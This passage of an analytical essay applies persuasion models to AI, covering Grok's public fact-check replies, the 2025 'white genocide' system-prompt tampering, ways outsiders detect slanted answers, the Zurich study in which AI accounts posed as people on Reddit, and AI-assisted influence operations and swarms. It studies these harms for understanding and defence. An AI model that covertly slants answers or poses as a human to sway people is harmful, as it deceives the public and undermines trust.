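xAI could try to tailor Grok's public replies to the person asking. Among the requests that Bobek and colleagues collected were some for jokes about the user based on the user's own posts, so Grok can apparently take account of who is asking.

In the vote with 1,001 users, the company's best private strategy when the measure was bad was usually to give 501 users the favourable case and the other 500 the truth. If all the users instead ask Grok in public, and 50 of them read everyone's answers, those 50 information-dominate the rest, so the company can't mislead them without misleading everyone. If the company knows who they are, it can give up on them and pick its 501 from the other 951. Its chance of success then falls only from 90% to 87%.

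Attentive readers therefore do little harm as long as they keep what they have seen to themselves. It takes only one of them to post two contradictory answers side by side where all the voters can see them:

| Who sees other people's answers | Tailored answers | One answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 90% | 60% |
| 50 people, who tell no one | 87% | 60% |
| 50 people, one of whom unexpectedly shows everybody | 30% | 60% |

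A company that expects users to share screenshots of Grok's answers would do better to give everyone the same answer. Readers are even more likely to notice inconsistent answers within a single thread. If ten people ask about the same post and Grok tells five that it is true and five that it is false, someone who reads three of the answers at random has an 83% chance of finding a contradiction. In this respect Grok's replies are more like public messages than private ones, so links between readers matter less.

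Grok's ordinary mistakes complicate this, because they can make it harder to tell when a company is tailoring its answers. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts and found that Grok gave conflicting answers about the same wartime claims. In the theorem's simplest examples, one "bad" report proves that the software is bad, since the company never sends one about good software. Suppose instead that an honest chatbot gets each answer wrong 20% of the time, independently and at the same rate for true and false claims. Someone who sees it call a claim true in one reply and false in another then learns nothing about whether the claim is true, and has little reason to suspect that the company tailored the answers.

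Tailoring is easier to tell from error when there are more replies. Ten answers from this honest chatbot would split five to five less than 3% of the time, so a string of evenly divided threads would look suspicious. But somebody has to collect and count the answers, and few people scrolling through X are likely to do that.

### The South Africa replies of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions by talking about "white genocide", the conspiracy theory that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide. A user who posted a video of a kitten playing with drops of water got a lecture on the subject, according to DiResta in *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*. Users who asked about a baseball player's salary or the new name of HBO's streaming service also got replies about it.

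Someone at xAI had changed the public reply bot's system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The company later said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often made similar claims about the country.

Users could see that something was wrong with Grok without access to xAI's systems. They posted screenshots of its irrelevant replies, as Engadget's *Grok gave X users its opinion on 'white genocide' in South Africa* describes, and the common thread was obvious to people who had seen a few of them. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck tested Grok with a photograph from a dog show and the question "is this true?", and it replied about attacks on white farmers. In Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus ... was 'unauthorized'* (2025), she said she thought someone had programmed the response,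 because chatbots normally vary their answers and these kept making nearly identical points. A single user of a private chatbot who got such a reply might have assumed it was a glitch.

Other users compared Grok's answers with its earlier ones. In March, Grok had contradicted a post by Musk about white genocide, saying that no trustworthy source supported his claims. Gizmodo reported that the person who had asked for that fact-check returned to the thread on the day of the incident to ask whether anything had changed. Grok answered that there was still no credible evidence. The new instruction was inept as persuasion because it made Grok raise the subject everywhere without making it argue consistently for one side. Many of the replies called the claim "highly debated" or controversial.

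Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. Late on 15 May, nearly two days after the change, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an unnamed employee who had bypassed its code review, and said the change broke its internal policies. It promised stricter checks on prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

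The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident in February. The promised checks did not prevent another public failure in July, when Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. PolitiFact describes screenshots of those posts, which no longer appear on Grok's account. The journalism researcher Alex Mahadevan told PolitiFact that a single sentence in a chatbot's instructions can fundamentally change how it responds.

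Publishing the prompt brings xAI a little closer to the commitment that Bayesian persuasion assumes, because people can read the rule Grok is supposed to follow. Public replies also give outsiders some way to check whether Grok follows it. Users of a private chatbot would have to pool their chats to do the same.

### Slants that nobody would screenshot

The May instruction was easy to catch because it produced answers unrelated to the question. Even a rare fault of this kind would probably be noticed. Renault and colleagues found that fact-check requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with Grok and Perplexity on X, which suggests that the two chatbots handled more than 80,000 interactions a day. At that volume, an instruction that made one reply in a thousand go off topic would produce about 80 such replies in public every day.

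A slanted answer doesn't look strange if it addresses the question. Platformer warned after the May incident that later interventions would be subtler. If Grok became slightly more willing to confirm claims that favoured one party, each reply might be defensible by itself, and only a count of many replies would reveal the change.

Because Grok replies in public, an outsider can count its verdicts and look for a shift. In Wack and Warren's data from early 2026, Grok judged posts to be true in 51.4% of the cases where it gave a clear verdict. If a new instruction raised that share by five percentage points, an outsider would need about 1,570 verdicts from before the change and 1,570 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Wack and Warren had verdicts on 19,042 posts from only two months. Detecting a one-point shift would take about 39,000 verdicts from each period.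 That is more than they had, but they collected only a tenth of the requests, so a larger sample could include enough.

The calculation assumes that people ask about the same mix of posts in both periods. A week with many false rumours would lower the share of true verdicts even if Grok hadn't changed. If Grok were slanted on only one narrow subject, there would also be far fewer replies to count. The user who repeated a question from March had a better method, which researchers could use on a large scale by asking Grok a fixed list of questions every week.

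Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Grok Chooses Republicans and OpenAI Chooses Democrats*, reports that the research studio Convovo asked two models to name a single candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%. The researchers used the models' developer interfaces and told the models not to hedge. The companies' consumer apps refused the same request, so the results don't show that Grok's public replies lean the same way.

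Outsiders have also begun monitoring Grok's public replies. The publication Indicator runs a dashboard of the posts that attract the most English-language fact-check requests to Grok, showing the median verdict for each. Such projects depend on X for access to the posts. After Grok's replies about South Africa disappeared, nobody could count them anymore, although screenshots remained.

### What onlookers believe

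A public answer can also end an argument, even if the answer is wrong. Migliarini and colleagues found that users often asked Grok to judge political disputes, such as which Nigerian presidential candidate was the most competent. An onlooker who trusts Grok may accept its answer without reading the rest of the thread.

Calling on Grok may also draw fewer personal attacks than correcting someone directly. Caramancion (2026), in *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, compared 50 corrections people wrote themselves with 50 that relied on Grok. Personal attacks followed 36 of the human corrections and none of the Grok ones. The sample was small, and people who tag Grok may differ from those who argue in their own words. Some of the Grok cases were also only questions about whether a claim was true, which give an opponent less reason to be angry. If the difference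 is real, more people will be willing to bring Grok's answers into a public conversation than to make the same point themselves.

Grok's answers seem to be about as reliable as a single professional fact-checker's opinion. Wack and Warren report that, in the latest version of Renault and colleagues' study, Grok's verdict matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time on 188 posts that three fact-checkers had rated. The fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time. In an earlier version, with 100 posts, Grok's rate was almost ten points lower than the fact-checkers'. With samples of this size, a gap of 1.4 points means little. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, and the fact-checkers' low agreement with each other suggests that many of these posts were hard to classify.

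Grok's answers often give onlookers little help in checking its verdicts. In Wack and Warren's data, only 30% of the answers named a source or gave a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that during the war in Iran in early 2026, some of Grok's replies were wrong, while others cited professional fact-checkers.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that fact-checks by the chatbots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when the survey named Grok as the source, but not when it named Perplexity. A reply from Grok may therefore settle an argument for only some of its readers. However, the participants read the fact-checks in a survey, and Wack and Warren, who used data from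 real threads, could not observe whether anyone believed the answers.

People on X can also tag Perplexity for a second opinion. On posts that both chatbots rated, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and 13.6% of the time one rated the post true and the other rated it false. A thread that contains both answers exposes its readers to competing senders. But because Republicans tend to ask Grok and Democrats Perplexity, many threads probably contain only one answer.

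X also has public corrections from Community Notes, short comments by volunteers that appear directly under a post if raters who usually disagree find them helpful. Everyone who sees the post can see the note, so it reaches far more people than a reply in the thread. But notes are slower and much rarer. In Bobek and colleagues' data, the median helpful note took 21 hours. In Wack and Warren's, only 3.3% of the posts that people asked Grok about had a visible note.

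Grok may be drawing effort away from these notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou estimated that Grok's launch reduced the number of people writing, rating and requesting notes over the following three months. Bobek and colleagues, however, found that the number of questions a post attracted did not predict whether it got a helpful note. Both findings could be right, since Grok might reduce volunteers' interest in general without affecting which posts they choose.

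If people come to rely on one chatbot, each of them may be better informed while the majority is wrong more often. Suppose that 45 people read a thread, and that each would be right about the claim 60% of the time when judging alone. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 91% of the time. Now suppose that Grok is right 80% of the time and all 45 accept its public reply. Each person's accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the majority's falls from 91% to 80%, because everyone is now wrong whenever Grok is. This happens even if nobody at xAI is trying to mislead anyone. A company that did want to persuade a critical mass of these readers would have to slant only one answer.

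## AI accounts that pose as members of the audience

An influence campaign can run accounts that look like other readers, whereas readers can see that Grok's replies on X come from a chatbot. Kerman and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover such accounts, because it assumes a fixed network in which everyone is a real receiver. A sender that can create accounts can try to add links wherever it wants, and can also supply agreement that seems to come from independent people.

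### Links made to order

Fake accounts can help a sender even if they fool nobody. Suppose one of the nine software customers is a hub linked to the other eight, and there are no other links. No new link among the nine can raise the company's value above 87%. But if the company creates a fake tenth account linked to the other eight customers and not to the hub, the company's value rises to 93%, the same as with isolated customers.

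Fake accounts can remove the protection of a fully linked audience. If all nine customers see each other's reports, the company succeeds 67% of the time. Suppose it gives each customer a different fake friend, posts its real message through that friend, and leaves the ordinary reports blank. Messages travel only one step in this model, so customers don't see what the other fakes post, and the company again succeeds 93% of the time. This works even if the customers know the company runs these accounts. But if they showed each other the fakes' posts, the company's chance would fall back to 67%.

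The company can't exceed 93% this way, because it can still mislead each customer about bad software at most half the time. To exceed that limit, it needs customers to mistake its accounts for real people.

### Four endorsements

Suppose a customer believes the software has a 1/3 chance of being good, then sees four accounts recommend it. A genuine user recommends good software 2/3 of the time and bad software 1/3 of the time, so each genuine endorsement doubles her odds that the software is good. Four genuine endorsements raise those odds from 1:2 to 8:1, a probability of 0.89.

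If the company runs all four accounts and they would praise anything, their endorsements carry no information and a customer's belief should stay at 1/3. If she takes them for genuine users, it will rise to 0.89. Her mistake differs from correlation neglect because her arithmetic is right and only her belief about who is posting is wrong.

Now suppose she thinks each account has a 50% chance of being a fake that always endorses. She then expects an account to praise good software with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6, and bad software with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. Each endorsement multiplies her odds that the software is good by only 1.25, and four of them raise her belief to about 0.55.

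| Share of accounts she thinks are fake | Belief after four endorsements | Endorsements needed to persuade her |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 2 |
| 25% | 0.72 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 4 |
| 75% | 0.42 | 8 |

The figures are the same if all four accounts belong to honest people, because her suspicion weakens their advice as much as it weakens the company's. Since these fakes never criticise, a critical post keeps its full force and still halves her odds. If she suspected a rival of running fake critics, she would have to discount criticism too.

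The cost of fakes and of suspicion shows up in how often she makes the right choice. With no neighbours at all, she rejects the software and is right 67% of the time. With four neighbours, who each either endorse or criticise it, she is right this often:

| | She trusts every account | She thinks half are fake |
|---|---|---|
| No account is fake | 79% | 72% |
| Half of the accounts are fake | 56% | 70% |

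If some of an audience member's neighbours in the network are fake accounts and she doesn't suspect it, she is worse off than if she had no neighbours. If she knows how common the fakes are, she avoids that harm but gets little benefit from her real neighbours. If she suspects fakes when there are none, she loses about half the benefit of having honest neighbours.

She might also suspect that one campaign runs the whole group. Suppose she thinks the accounts are equally likely to be all fake or all genuine. Her belief then rises to 39% after two endorsements, but falls to 37% after four and about 34% after ten. It falls because real users would rarely all agree, so each further endorsement makes a campaign seem more likely.

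### A companion that gives in

A fake neighbour might also persuade by example, without adding any evidence. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had 480 people chat with an AI that urged them to eat more healthily. In three of the four groups, a second AI named Yuu joined the chat as another target of the persuasion. Yuu raised doubts at first, then gave in on the third of five turns in two of these groups and held out to the end in the other. Two groups also had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand.

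The table compares each group's change in attitude, on a five-point scale, with that of people who faced the persuader alone:

| Yuu's behaviour | Difference from having no companion |
|---|---|
| Chats first, then gives in | +0.27 |
| Gives in without a chat first | −0.16 |
| Chats first, never gives in | −0.36 |

Only the last difference is statistically significant. People changed 0.63 points more when Yuu gave in after a chat than when it held out, but the experiment doesn't show that a companion who gives in is better for the persuader than no companion.

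At each turn, participants also rated how far they had accepted the persuasion, and their ratings jumped when Yuu gave in. Sasaki and Inaba attribute this to conformity. Part of the jump may have been a recovery, because participants had accepted the persuasion less than the control group while Yuu was still raising doubts.

The interface labeled Yuu a dialogue agent, so the effect did not depend on presenting it as a person. If the result holds in online discussions, where the subjects are more contentious than eating regular meals, one commenter who visibly remains unpersuaded may do more to protect readers than one fake account pretending to be persuaded does to sway them.

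### Undisclosed comments on Reddit

The best-known field test of AI accounts posing as people took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their view.

Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to comment on 1,061 of these posts between November 2024 and March 2025. Language models wrote 16 drafts for each post, another model picked the best, and a researcher checked it for harmful content. In their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers reported how often the comments earned a delta:

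| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI that also had a profile of the poster | 18% |
| AI trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The profiles gave each poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model inferred from their earlier posts. The profiles made almost no difference. The AI with profiles did better than 99% of users and 98% of those with a long record of deltas.

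The comparison with humans has weaknesses. The researchers left out 583 posts, more than half of the total, that later disappeared from the forum. The people who kept their posts up may have been unusually open to persuasion. A delta is a public courtesy as well as a sign of a changed mind, and nobody checked whether the new views lasted.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes AI accounts that posed as people, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Bayesian persuasion does not cover this tactic, because using a false persona misrepresents where the evidence comes from. Readers may give a survivor's testimony great weight because it seems to offer information they could not have learned elsewhere.

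The researchers wrote that users never suggested that an AI might be behind the comments. But according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts, though the order of events is unclear.

The forum's moderators told members about the study in April 2025 and objected that the researchers had experimented on people without consent, broken the forum's ban on AI comments and impersonated vulnerable people. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs a research group on online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Such suspicion,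 which also arose in the endorsement example, harms honest members.

The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The university formally warned the lead researcher but initially declined to block publication because it considered the risks minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish. They also said they had permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

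Even if the results are accurate, they provide little evidence about the effects of faked agreement between accounts. The researchers' system chose one reply to each post, and the researchers measured how that reply affected the person who wrote the post. They did not test several accounts backing each other up or measure what onlookers came to believe.

### Operations that AI companies have exposed

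Real influence campaigns use groups of accounts that back each other up. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 accounts, each with its own persona, on X and Facebook for political clients in several countries. Claude wrote posts and decided when an account should like, share, comment on or ignore other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their content went viral. The operator seemed to prefer long-term engagement with moderate political messages.

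Banning such an operator from one company's models doesn't necessarily stop it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links this operation to an actor whose accounts the company had shut down the year before.

OpenAI rates many of the operations it finds on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. The table shows four cases from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026):

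| Campaign | Who the accounts posed as | Observed reach | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina | Local news outlets and their readers | Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions; some articles ran in regional news | Low 4 |
| Material from the Russian network Rybar | Unconnected users of X and Telegram | 57 to more than 150,000 views for tweets from one batch | High 3 |
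| Chinese campaigns about American data centres and tariffs | Mostly ordinary social media users, including Americans | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| The "International Burke Institute", run at least partly from Russia | Experts and everyday users | Few views for most posts; 10,000 to 20,000 followers for typical Telegram channels | Low 3 |

The Rybar tweets allow a rare comparison because six of the seven tweets generated with a single prompt later appeared on different accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the AI text.

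A campaign can create accounts at almost no cost, but an account is linked to a real person only if that person reads its posts. This limits the advantage of being able to choose which links to create. In the Argentinian case, the fake readers mostly commented on articles that the operation itself had produced. Their comments looked like a discussion, but few real people saw them.

A larger operation does not necessarily solve this problem. OpenAI also found a user connected to Chinese law enforcement whose status reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without its help. OpenAI found videos with fewer than ten views, and the most-viewed meme it found had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed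 almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

An operation exposed in October 2026 had much more success. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian campaign in Latin America built around a fake research centre. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI placed the campaign in Category 5, making it the first operation the company had disrupted at that level. The operators said that news outlets had picked up their false stories.

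AI-generated neighbours do not seem to explain that success. According to Bot Mutiny, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior, and OpenAI usually did not see them create campaign content with it. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Much of its published material was their own research. They were more convincing than invented community members because they were real ones.

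The Iranian operation in the same report also relied on existing audiences. It used seven fake Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

AI companies can see how people use their own models but not everything that happens elsewhere, and the Chinese operation also ran models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers. A campaign that passes for a group of ordinary users may never appear in these reports. The cases also provide little evidence about the strongest models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers influence operations from December 2025 to August 2026, none of which used the company's most capable models. Views and reactions don't measure changes of opinion, so even a widely seen post may have persuaded nobody.

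### Campaigns that text voters in their own name

Political campaigns also use AI to talk to voters without having it pose as a fellow voter. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that a growing number of candidates in the 2026 US midterms had chatbots text voters. The campaigns supplied approved material and instructions. The chatbots could hold thousands of conversations in a day, record what voters cared about and, in some cases, try to change their minds.

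One of these candidates, Ace Parsi, was a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia. He described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and wanted to block new data centres that lacked local support. He said using the chatbots was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign, and that they were another way to make people feel heard.

A voter who knows that a text comes from a campaign also knows what the sender wants. If ten of her friends get the same argument, she can recognise that it comes from one campaign rather than from ten people who hold that opinion. Fake accounts hide the sender, so she can't tell what the sender wants or that the messages share a source.

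Using AI to persuade voters may still save a campaign money, though less than the low cost of generating text suggests, because the campaign also has to pay to reach people. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading a voter with AI costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

### Swarms

The main worry about fake accounts is that AI could soon run them in large groups. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals in varied styles, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight and can operate across platforms. Older bot networks were easier to detect because they mostly repeated scripts.

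A swarm could combine several advantages that the sender in the theorem has but real persuaders usually lack. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to map social networks, enter particular communities and tailor messages to each one. They are especially concerned about "synthetic consensus", in which agents plant the same view in many separate communities so that it seems to have broad support. People may follow what their peers appear to think more than the evidence. If many people copy the same false majority, their errors no longer cancel out, as with the 45 readers who all trusted Grok.

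Schroeder and colleagues say that the harms from AI-run fake accounts depend on how platforms, media and governments respond. They note that when Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake accounts on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But they think AI could remove some of the limits on human-run campaigns, such as their cost and slow pace.

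Researchers have not yet documented a swarm with large effects on public opinion. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to Africa, finds that the components are emerging but that nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but questions whether those campaigns influence public opinion. Simon argues that changing someone's existing view is even harder than getting their attention.

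The lack of observed effects is evidence against large shifts in opinion, but small ones could go undetected. Suppose a campaign reaches an audience of a million people as unevenly as the Russian campaign did, and changes the minds of one in twenty of the 10,000 most exposed people. An ordinary opinion survey would miss a change of 500 people, or 0.05% of the audience, but a change that small could decide a very close vote.

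A swarm might also do damage without persuading anyone. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome being exposed because it spreads doubt, and that people may mistake real users for bots. They suggest letting people post anonymously after a platform verifies that they are human. In the endorsement example, if this lowered the share of accounts that the customer suspects from 50% to 10%, four honest endorsements would raise her belief to 0.82 instead of 0.55. But many people lack identification, criminals can hijack verified accounts, and a dissident may not trust any platform to keep her identity secret.
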